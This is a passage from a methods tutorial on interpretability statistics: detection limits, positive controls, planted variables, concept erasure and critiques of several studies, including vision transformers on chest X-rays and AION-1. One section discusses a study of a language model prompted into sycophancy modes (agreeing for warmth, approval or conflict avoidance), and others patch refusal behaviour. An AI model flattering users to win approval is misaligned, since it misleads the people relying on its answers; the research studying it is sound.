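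The same paper uses the rule that the smallest effect a test can detect with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). For accuracy on 200 sentences, this is 9.9 points. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail, lists this limit for each of its control experiments. The differences were all under 3 points, but the detection limits were 17 to 23 points, so the study does not claim that the conditions were equivalent.

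An interval can also be too narrow. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), an intervention left one model's text unchanged in 2,975 of 2,988 cases. Results like this can produce an interval with both ends at exactly zero. The intervention was rarely strong enough to change the most likely next token, so the zeros reflect how coarse the measure is. Counting changed answers in a swap experiment has the same weakness.

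*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) warns against comparing two effects by whether each exceeds its detection limit, because this does not show whether they differ. In an early result from 11 pairs of prompts, a model's refusals seemed to depend on something other than the moral features the paper had identified. With 23 pairs, patching only those features did affect refusal, by 0.028 compared with 0.083 for the full patch, and both effects exceeded the limit of 0.024. Likewise, a significant joint result alongside non-significant single-head results doesn't show that the heads have a larger effect together, which would require an interval on the difference.

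### Showing that the test can succeed

A test can give a narrow interval and still be unable to detect the variable, because the interval only accounts for the limited number of test sentences. Reblitz-Richardson found such a test in a study of refusal, where he measured how much of a given direction lay inside the space spanned by directions for moral content. At the token where the model decides whether to refuse, known moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions with the same covariance as the activations reached 0.557 at their 95th percentile. A low score for refusal would therefore not have shown that it lay outside the space, since directions known to be inside scored low too. The activations at that token varied in only about 15 effective dimensions, too few for the test to tell moral directions from random ones.

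This comparison is a positive control, a run of the same test on something known to be present. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used positive controls to check an ablation test on features found by sparse autoencoders. The controls were directions that follow the gradient of a particular word's score, so they should affect that word. The test detected 90% of these directions in two setups with a small Pythia model. In two setups with a larger Pythia model, removing the directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the controls could not validate the test there.

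Where the controls worked, the test supported 40% of the features that seemed to represent a word. The other 60% may still be relevant, because a feature can fail one test and pass another. Across all four setups, the ablation test supported 45% of the features, a test that activated features where they were normally inactive supported 65%, and 70% passed at least one of the two.

For the cat sentence, a simple positive control is the animal, which is certainly present at the second "cat". The animal is easy to decode, so success shows little more than that the code works. The researcher should also plant a variable of known strength. She gives each sentence a random label $B$ of +1 or −1, unrelated to the text, and adds it to the recorded head outputs:

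$$z_h' = z_h + \frac{\delta_h}{2}\,\sigma_h\, B\, u_h$$

Here $u_h$ is a random direction of length 1, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along it, and $\delta_h$ is the shift between the two labels in standard deviations.

Before calling a variable absent, a researcher should test the probe on variables planted in three ways. Let $\delta_h$ be the distance between the variable's two class means in head $h$, measured in noise standard deviations. For a localized variable, she sets $\delta_h$ to 2.4 in one head and 0 in the others. For a pooled variable, she sets it to 0.3 in all 64 heads. If the noise is independent across heads, the best possible accuracy is 88% in both cases. For a synergistic variable, she plants two random labels in separate heads, each at 2.4, and trains the probe to predict whether they differ (their XOR), which lowers the best possible accuracy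 to 80%.

She repeats each planting perhaps 50 times, with new labels and directions, and reports how often the complete procedure finds the variable. With 400 training sentences, 200 test sentences and independent noise, the recovery rates should be roughly:

| Planted variable | 64 single-head probes, corrected | Joint linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| In one head | over 99% | over 99% |
| In all 64 heads | 16% | over 99% |
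| XOR of two heads | 2–3% | 2–3% |

The rates in the last row reflect only false alarms. A probe that decodes the two labels separately and then combines them would find the XOR about a third of the time, and nearly always with 4,000 training sentences, but the researcher has to know which two labels to look for. Correlated noise in a real layer will change all these rates, so she should plant the variable in real activations instead of relying on the formula.

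Planting a variable also shows how strong an encoding must be for a probe's score to rule it out. With 4,000 training sentences and 4,096 inputs, a joint probe would score only about 55% on a variable that an ideal probe could decode with 65% accuracy. A result that rules out a joint-probe score of 55% therefore rules out encodings that an ideal probe could decode with more than 65% accuracy, but weaker ones may still be present.

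A planted label cannot validate ablations or swaps, because the model never learned to use it. Those tests need a variable that the model is known to use. For group ablation, the name mover heads and their backups in GPT-2 small would work, since a method that misses their joint effect is unlikely to find a subtler one. Reblitz-Richardson used another check when a patch in Llama had inconsistent effects on refusal across prompts. The same patch changed the model's moral judgements consistently, which showed that the patch worked. Refusal was already close to its maximum on those prompts, so it had little room to change.

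### Testing other positions, layers and MLPs

A well-supported null result at one site does not rule out finding the verb at another. A head in a later layer may bring the verb to the second "cat", or an MLP may combine information that the heads deliver separately. Before calling the verb absent from a larger part of the model, the researcher should test the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs in every layer, at every position from the verb onwards.

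Testing more sites requires a stricter correction, which modestly increases the number of sentences needed. Detecting 56% accuracy takes about 1,430 sentences for 240 sites (12 layers × 20 positions), compared with 1,220 for 64 heads.

Reblitz-Richardson reports a null result that depended on the layer. A patch that removed harmful content from a request changed Llama's refusal measure by −0.12, −0.11 and −0.20 at layers 8, 12 and 14. At layer 16 the change was only −0.014, apparently because earlier layers had already determined the refusal. Someone who tested only layer 16 might have concluded that removing the harmful content had no effect.

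### A chest X-ray classifier

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) interpret a null result as evidence that information is spread across attention heads. They studied vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat the patches like tokens. They were concerned that a classifier might rely on hospital codes and other text in the corner of an X-ray instead of the lungs.

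In a general-purpose model with 144 heads, one head, 8.10, concentrated on the top left corner of the X-rays. In 123 of 200 X-rays, labelled the "spurious" group, the head's attention to that corner was more than twice its attention to the centre. Painting over the corner with realistic texture raised the head's attention to the lungs by a factor of 1.52 in this group and hardly changed it in the other 77 images. This is good evidence that the contents of the corner affect where the head attends.

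Muhumuza and Kalenzi then set the output of head 8.10 to zero in a classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays, and its prediction changed for 5% of the images. When they also removed heads 7.2 and 9.3, about 10% changed. Neither test affected the spurious group more than the other images (p = 0.340 for one head and 0.532 for three). They concluded that the annotation signal is encoded redundantly across more heads than they had found.

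The results fit non-use and redundancy equally well. If the classifier ignores the annotation, removing three heads disturbs its other computations, so predictions change about as often in both groups. If many heads hold copies, removing three of them also has no special effect on the spurious group. The rise from 5% to 10% doesn't help decide between these explanations because the study has no matched groups of other heads for comparison.

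The data are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of these heads. The percentages for the two groups imply the following counts:

| Heads removed | Changed, spurious group | Changed, other images | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.10 | 6 of 123 | 4 of 77 | −0.3 | −6.6 to +5.9 |
| 8.10, 7.2 and 9.3 | 12 of 123 | 9 of 77 | −1.9 | −10.8 to +7.0 |

(The counts for three heads add up to 21, or 10.5%, although the paper reports 10.0%.) The interval for three heads comes from the usual standard error of a difference between two proportions:

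$$\sqrt{\frac{0.098 \times 0.902}{123} + \frac{0.117 \times 0.883}{77}} = 0.045$$

By the 2.8 rule, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more, which is larger than the share of predictions that changed in either group. The published p-values probably compare shifts in the classifier's confidence, since the counts of changed predictions would give p-values of about 0.92 and 0.67. Confidence is the more sensitive measure, but the paper reports neither the size of the group difference nor an interval for it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi repeated the single ablation in a second classifier, but only one prediction in 200 changed, so the replication gives almost no evidence about a difference between the groups.

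It is also unclear whether they ablated the right heads. They found head 8.10 in the checkpoint `vit-base-patch16-224`, but the classifier they ablated was trained on X-rays from a different checkpoint, `vit-base-patch16-224-in21k`, according to its model card, codewithdark's *Chest X-ray Image Classifier*. The two checkpoints may be closely related, and head 8.10 may behave similarly in both. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi trained the first checkpoint on X-rays themselves, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images. But they report no measurement of its attention in the classifier they ablated, and they sorted the images by its behaviour in the other model.

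The evidence for the other two heads is weaker still. They qualified because their attention was concentrated, but neither put more than about 9% of it on any one patch, while head 8.10 put up to 35% on one. The study does not show that they attend to the corner. The experiment removed one suspected carrier and two heads with no known connection to annotations.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi reject the idea that the model doesn't use the signal, because their image edits show that the signal is present. The edits changed where a head attends, but that does not show that the head's output affects the diagnosis. In *The Gate Always Closes* (2026), a study of extra signals added to vision-language models, certain reserved positions received 33 to 40 times as much attention as expected by chance, even when they contained only zeros. Heavy attention to a position is therefore poor evidence that a model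 uses what is there.

Some straightforward tests would decide the matter:

1. Run the classifier on the original and repainted images and compare its scores for each diagnosis. As a control, repaint an equally large area without text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi already have the repainted images.
2. Measure what head 8.10 attends to in the classifier itself, and sort the images by whether a person sees text in the corner.
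3. If repainting changes the diagnosis, copy head outputs from the repainted run into the original run, starting with head 8.10 and adding more. The size of the group needed to reproduce the change shows how widely the heads share the signal.
4. As a positive control, train a classifier on X-rays where an artificial stamp predicts the diagnosis, confirm that it relies on the stamp, and repeat the ablations.

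The first test is also relevant to the paper's broader claim that evaluating outputs cannot reveal this kind of shortcut. Repainting removes the annotation from every head at once, so if the classifier relies on the annotation, some of its scores should change no matter how many heads carry the signal.

### Ten heads and three kinds of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, make a similar inference in a stronger study. They prompted a 9-billion-parameter language model to agree with people out of warmth, to gain approval or to avoid conflict. Probes on the residual stream distinguished these modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards, and were still 96.7% accurate when the prompt suggested the mode only through a situation rather than a described personality. The model therefore encodes the modes, or at least features of the text that accompany them.

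One study tested the importance of the 96 heads in six layers of a 42-layer model. It measured the damage from removing heads by KL divergence, or how much the next-word probabilities changed. Removing the ten most important heads together had 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer. The study took this as confirmation that the encoding is distributed.

A small joint effect is equally consistent with a mode that depends mostly on other components. The experiment left 86 heads in the tested layers untouched, along with all the heads in the other 36 layers and every MLP. Removing the full layer is also a poor comparison, because it disrupts grammar, topic and everything else the layer contributes. Even if ten heads carried the whole difference between the modes, they could account for only a few percent of that disruption.

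The comparison of joint and single effects does not settle it either. For two of the modes, removing all ten heads did 1.27 and 1.48 times as much damage as the single removals added together. That might suggest backup heads, but KL divergence can produce the same result without them. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the small changes in the word scores from removing each head, and the changes simply add up, the joint damage is approximately

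$$\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(v_1 + v_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(v_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(v_2) + \operatorname{Cov}(v_1, v_2)$$

with the variance weighted by the model's word probabilities. The joint damage exceeds the sum whenever the two heads tend to push the same words up or down. Ten heads with identical effects would give a ratio of ten, even if none of them ever reacted to the loss of another.

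If the heads push in opposite directions, removing them together does less damage than the sum of their single removals. This could explain why removing six of the heads together did only 17% to 24% of the damage that their single removals added up to. Jain and colleagues attribute this to compensation between the heads, and describe heads 10 and 11 of layer 22, for example, as backups for each other. But in the warm mode, the single effects of these two heads add up to 0.019, and their joint effect is only 0.004. As with the jet classifier, this is the opposite of what backups would produce, since removing both backups should do more damage than the sum of removing each alone.

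A joint swap would be a better test. The researchers could copy the outputs of all 96 heads from an approval-seeking run into a conflict-avoiding run on the same situation and check whether the response becomes more flattering. If it does, they can look for the smallest group of heads that has the same effect. If it does not, they should extend the swap to other layers before drawing conclusions about how the heads share the mode.

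### When to say "distributed" and when to say "absent"

A variable counts as distributed only if a joint probe, group ablation or joint swap succeeds beyond its controls, and single-head tests with a stated detection limit fail to account for that success. It counts as absent only if a test gives a null result whose uncertainty interval excludes the smallest effect that matters, and that test has found effects of that size at the same site. If neither condition holds, the question is still open.

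With invented numbers for the cat sentence, a researcher could report a distributed variable like this:

> A joint linear probe on the 64 heads of layer 8 decoded the verb at the final token in 86% of 2,000 new sentences (95% interval 84–88%), compared with 58% for the best single head. Accuracy rose gradually as we added heads, in every random order we tried, so we call the encoding pooled. We did not test whether the model uses this encoding.

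For an absent variable, she could write:

> At the final token, we found no linear encoding of the verb in the 64 heads of layer 8. The joint probe scored 50.4% on 2,000 new sentences, and the 90% interval (48.6–52.2%) was entirely below our preset margin of 55%. The same procedure found a planted variable with an ideal accuracy of 65% in 49 of 50 runs when it was in one head and in 48 of 50 when it was spread over all 64. It succeeded in only 1 of 50 runs when the variable was an XOR, so our result does not cover XOR-like encodings. It also does not cover other positions or layers.

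The chest X-ray results justify a more limited statement:

> Removing head 8.10 and two other heads did not change predictions more often in the spurious group than in other images (difference −1.9 points, 95% interval −10.8 to +7.0). We do not know whether the classifier uses the annotation.

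## Reading the results together, with one variable followed through every test

Arrangements that look the same in one test usually differ in another, so a researcher has to read the results together. The table shows the pattern of results to expect for each conclusion, provided every test could have detected an effect large enough to matter.

| Verdict | V changed in the input | Probes: one head, then all | Ablation: one head, then the group | V swapped in the group |
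|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localized | Output follows V | One head scores as well as all of them | One head accounts for the group's damage | Works with that head alone |
| Redundant | Output follows V | Several heads come close to the joint score | Little damage from one, much from the group | Works; one head has a partial effect at most |
| Pooled | Output follows V | Weak scores alone, high joint score | Small losses that add up | Works; the effect grows head by head |
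| Synergistic | Output follows V | Weak scores alone, high joint score, perhaps only with a nonlinear probe | Large damage from single heads | Works; single heads have erratic effects |
| Encoded but unused | Output ignores V or gets it from another site | High joint score | No more damage than matched controls | Changes nothing |
| Absent at this site | Either | Joint probe fails | No more damage than matched controls | Changes nothing |
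| Undecided | Either | Missing, imprecise or conflicting | Missing, imprecise or conflicting | Missing, imprecise or conflicting |

The encoding of V and its use can belong in different rows. If twelve heads all encode V but the model reads it from only one of them, the encoding is redundant and the use is localized.

As with the OR and AND pairs, restoring heads as well as removing them makes the ablation results easier to interpret. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use both searches to sort a model's connections. They warn that the two searches need comparable thresholds, because an additive connection that passes only one threshold would look like part of an AND or an OR.

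A finding of "encoded but unused" also holds only for the tested site. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets. A probe could decode the nesting depth, but removing the directions it used had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention to the bracket that needed closing lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a random position. The depth directions had looked unused, but intervening on queries and keys showed that they help determine where the head attends.

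### Galaxy size in AION-1

*AION-1* (Parker, Lanusse and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of astronomy models with 300 million to 3.1 billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* applies most of the tests in the table to the smallest one.

The task is to predict a galaxy's redshift, which measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light and indicates how far away it is. The model receives eight brightness measurements, an estimate of the dust in the Milky Way and, optionally, an image divided into 576 tokens. Every token can attend to every other. The model has 12 blocks, each with an attention layer of 12 heads followed by an MLP layer. The researchers left the blocks unchanged and trained a small network, the readout, to predict redshift from the final tokens. The readout explained 0.869 of the variance in redshift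 (R²) without the image and 0.931 with it.

Most of this gain depends on block 1. When the researchers gave each galaxy another galaxy's image, R² fell to −0.13. They then restored only what block 1 adds to the residual stream, using its values from the run with the right image. This brought R² back to 0.931, and restoring any other block instead did not.

The variable is spatial extent, which the researchers measure by comparing the light inside a small central aperture with the galaxy's total light:

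$$V = -2.5 \log_{10}\left(\frac{F_{\text{aperture}}}{F_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

If half of the light falls outside the aperture, $V$ is 0.75. In the most extended fifth of the galaxies, at least 84% does.

For the input test, the researchers replaced each image with a compact blob or a heavily blurred copy, keeping the brightness the same. The blob reduced R² from 0.931 to 0.556, and the blur reduced it to 0.766. With the blob, R² fell most for extended galaxies, from 0.934 to 0.309, while with the blur it fell most for compact ones. The researchers conclude that the model uses extent, because if the images had lowered R² only by looking unnatural, they should have affected all galaxies alike.

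That argument is too strong. A blob changes the image of a large galaxy more than it changes the image of a small one, so a model that reacts to any change in the image could produce the same pattern. Both edits also remove other structure, such as spiral arms. Shrinking or enlarging the galaxy's own image would be a cleaner test, especially if the researchers also checked whether a smaller galaxy gets a higher predicted redshift. Still, extent or something closely tied to it very probably affects the prediction.

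### Every head encodes extent, and Head 1 encodes it best

The researchers averaged each block 1 head's output over all tokens and trained a linear probe to predict extent from the average:

| Heads given to the probe | R² for extent |
|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.767 |
| Each of the other heads alone | 0.448 to 0.643 |
| All heads except Head 1 | 0.771 |
| All twelve heads | 0.891 |

Most of this information is redundant. Head 1's score and the joint score of the other eleven heads add up to 1.538, but all twelve heads together score only 0.891, so the overlap is about 0.65. Head 1 adds 0.12 that a linear probe cannot get from the others. Leaving out any other single head lowers the joint score by at most 0.006.

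Some of the information was present before the heads in block 1 acted. A probe on the average token at the input to block 1 reaches 0.577, and seven of the twelve heads score lower. These heads may only be passing on what was in the tokens, although the comparison somewhat favors the input, which has 768 numbers while a head output has 64. The joint score of 0.891 shows that block 1 makes extent much easier to read, but not that every head contributes.

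Head 1's output varies mostly along one direction, which follows each token's distance from the centre of the image, so it also looks like a head that measures size. Yet setting its output to zero lowers the readout's R² by only 0.0005, with an interval from 0.0002 to 0.0008. The loss stays under 0.002 in every fifth of the galaxies, from the most compact to the most extended. This null result is well supported because the interval excludes a loss of more than about 1% of the gain from adding the image, and the same ablation of Head 3 has a large effect.

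The researchers also swapped Head 1's output between compact and extended galaxies at the same redshift. They expected each galaxy's prediction to move towards the other's, but it moved by less than 1% of the difference between them. However, when two galaxies have the same redshift, their predictions differ almost entirely because of errors, and there is little reason to expect swapping extent to transfer those errors.

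The average shift is more informative. Predicted redshift rose by 0.0009 when an extended galaxy received a compact one's output, and fell by 0.0004 in the reverse swap. The signs match a model that treats smaller-looking galaxies as more distant, but the shifts are tiny. Without a control swap between galaxies of the same extent, even the signs are weak evidence.

### Erasing extent from the block's output

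Ablating a head removes everything it carries, whereas linear concept erasure removes one variable from all the activations at a site and changes the rest as little as possible. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats concept erasure as a form of ablation, which can show whether a model uses a concept but not how.

The study used LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, a method from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. Let $x$ be the activations, $\mu$ their mean and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, and let $\sigma$ list the covariance of each activation with V. For a single numerical variable, the erased activations are

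$$r(x) = x - \sigma\,\frac{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1}\sigma}$$

The fraction is a single number, the reading of the best linear probe for V up to a scale factor. LEACE multiplies it by $\sigma$ and subtracts the result. The covariance of the new activations with V is then

$$\sigma - \sigma\,\frac{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1}\sigma}{\sigma^\top \Sigma^{-1}\sigma} = 0$$

When the covariance is zero, no linear predictor of V has a lower squared error than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit (with or without a constant term) makes the covariance zero with a smaller average squared change to the activations.

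Two heads that output $V+N$ and $N$ show how LEACE works across heads. Only the first head varies with $V$, so $\sigma = (1, 0)$. The best probe takes the difference between the two heads, which is $V$. LEACE subtracts that difference from the first head, leaving $N$ in both.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear decoders. In the XOR example, neither bit has any covariance with $V$, so LEACE changes nothing and a nonlinear decoder can still read $V$. The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts this with a constraint within each group of the task. Suppose extent $V$ and redshift $Z$ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Then $V - 2Z$ has zero covariance with $V$, but it determines $V$ exactly among galaxies with the same redshift.

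The researchers erased extent from block 1's output and let the remaining blocks run. They trained new probes at each later stage, and repeated the procedure with an eraser fitted to shuffled extent labels as a control:

| Stage | Extent, normal run | Extent, after erasure | Redshift, normal run | Redshift, after erasure | Redshift, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 output | 0.903 | 0 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
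| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| After block 2's MLP | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Extent is decodable again almost immediately, after a single attention layer. The final redshift probe loses 0.054, compared with 0.011 for the control.

The loss in redshift decodability shrinks from 0.105 at block 1's output to 0.006 after block 2's attention, then grows to 0.054 by the end. The researchers describe the change from 0.105 to 0.054 by writing that decodability "recovers only partly", but the stages in between suggest a different reading. After block 2's attention, the rest of the model adds 0.095 to the redshift score in a normal run, 0.085 in the control and only 0.048 after erasure. Whatever the eraser removed apparently helps the later blocks compute redshift, which is better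 evidence that the model uses it than a partial recovery would be.

Two features of the experiment make it hard to conclude that they needed extent itself. The 0.054 loss was measured with a new linear probe rather than the trained readout, so it does not measure how much worse the model's own predictions become. The control may also have been too mild. The researchers fitted the eraser to the average over all tokens but applied it to each token separately. When they did this to Head 3's output in another experiment, even a shuffled-label eraser did more damage than removing the whole head. The eraser for extent may therefore have distorted individual tokens more than its control did. A fairer control would change the tokens by the same amount, or erase a different property that is just as closely related to redshift.

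### What can bring extent back

Fitting the eraser to an average also leaves an easy route for extent to return. Suppose each token holds two numbers. The first equals $V$ everywhere. The second is $+V$ in tokens at the edge of the image and $-V$ in an equal number of tokens at the centre, so its average is always zero. An eraser fitted to the average removes the first number and leaves the second alone. If a head in the next block gives the edge tokens 60% of its attention and the central ones 40%, the second number becomes

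$$0.6\,V - 0.4\,V = 0.2\,V$$

in its output, and a probe on the average can read extent again. The model has not recomputed anything here. The values that used to cancel simply no longer do.

Block 2 might instead compute extent again from the image. Extent depends on how light is distributed over the image, and removing one direction from each token leaves most of the image intact. Block 1 works from that image to make extent much easier to decode, so block 2 may well be able to do the same. The researchers say their results do not establish whether the model recomputes the erased representation or forms a different one. It would help to fit a separate eraser to individual tokens at each position. If extent still returned after block 2's attention, the model would have to be combining different tokens or using a nonlinear encoding.

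### Head 3 and the verdict

Head 3 is almost the reverse of Head 1:

| | Head 1 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent decoded from the head alone | 0.767, best of 12 | 0.448, worst of 12 |
| Loss in redshift R² when zeroed | 0.0005 | 0.052 |

Replacing Head 3's output with its average does even more damage (0.099) than replacing it with zero. The damage is greatest for dusty galaxies, although probes find little information about dust in the head, and erasing that information does no more harm than a control. The researchers tested several other ideas about what Head 3 computes and found no support for any of them.

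They conclude that extent is "used but not localized". Their evidence that it is used comes from changing the image, which tests the whole model, while their evidence that it is not localized comes mostly from probes on the heads of block 1. These results can be connected only if the prediction gets extent from those heads, and another of their experiments makes this doubtful.

In that experiment, the researchers replaced the outputs of the eleven block 1 heads other than Head 3 with their averages, which made those outputs the same for every galaxy. The readout's R² fell only from 0.931 to 0.928. Together, the eleven heads hold nearly all the extent information that a probe can find in the layer, but averaging their outputs hardly reduces the prediction's accuracy. Even if the whole loss came from the most extended fifth of galaxies, R² there would drop by only about 0.013, assuming their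 redshifts vary about as much as those of the full sample and no other group improved.

This also rules out the simplest explanation for Head 1's small effect, which is that the other ten heads in this group cover for it. If they did, removing all eleven would do more damage than the single removals added together. The single losses add up to 0.009, while the joint loss is 0.0025. (The comparison is rough because the single removals used zeros and the joint one used averages.)

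The study therefore shows that extent is redundantly encoded across the heads of block 1, but it doesn't show that redshift prediction depends on extent from those heads. Extent could reach the prediction through Head 3, whose output still contains some. The use of extent in block 1 would then be localized in the head where probes find the least of it. Extent could also come from later blocks, since the image tokens remain in the residual stream and block 1's MLP still processes them. The researchers could test the Head 3 possibility by erasing extent from that head's output and running the trained readout, as they did for dust.

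### The swap that would settle it

The study swapped extent in one head but never in all twelve together. To do this, the researchers could run the model on a galaxy's original image and on a shrunken copy with the same total brightness. They would then copy head outputs in block 1 from the second run into the first. The possible explanations predict different shifts in redshift, measured as a share of the shift that the shrunken image itself produces:

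| Heads copied from the shrunken image | Extent comes through Head 3 | The other eleven heads supply it | Later layers measure it themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 3 | All | None | None |
| The other eleven | None | All | None |
| All twelve | All | All | None |

Real results would probably fall between these extremes. The experiment that averaged the eleven heads makes the middle column unlikely, unless later layers can take over when those heads stop carrying extent. The reverse swap would test for such backups by running the model on the shrunken image while holding all twelve heads at their values for the original image. If the prediction still shifted as much as it does without the swap, extent would be reaching it by a route that does not need these heads.

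Later blocks do contribute something. Replacing block 2's contribution alone with the one it makes for another galaxy's image lowers R² from 0.931 to 0.892, although this swap changes everything about the image, not just extent. If the reverse swap pointed to later blocks, Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation method could be used to look for the heads responsible, with the eleven heads as the primary set.

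A swap in block 1 cannot show whether the prediction depends on the linear form of extent that returns after erasure. To test this, the researchers could also erase extent after every later layer. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing, and fit each eraser only after applying the earlier ones, because every erasure changes the activations that follow. When they scrubbed part of speech from a language model with 7 billion parameters, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, so damage to other information can easily be mistaken for evidence that the model uses the erased concept.

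In AION-1, the erasers should be fitted to individual tokens, and their effect should be measured with the trained readout. If erasing extent once worsens the readout's predictions only slightly, but erasing it at every layer (scrubbing) worsens them much more than a matched control does, the prediction relies on extent that later blocks restore. If scrubbing worsens predictions no more than the control does, redshift prediction does not need a linear representation of extent after block 1, and the blob and the blur must have worsened predictions by changing a nonlinear encoding of extent or something else in the image.
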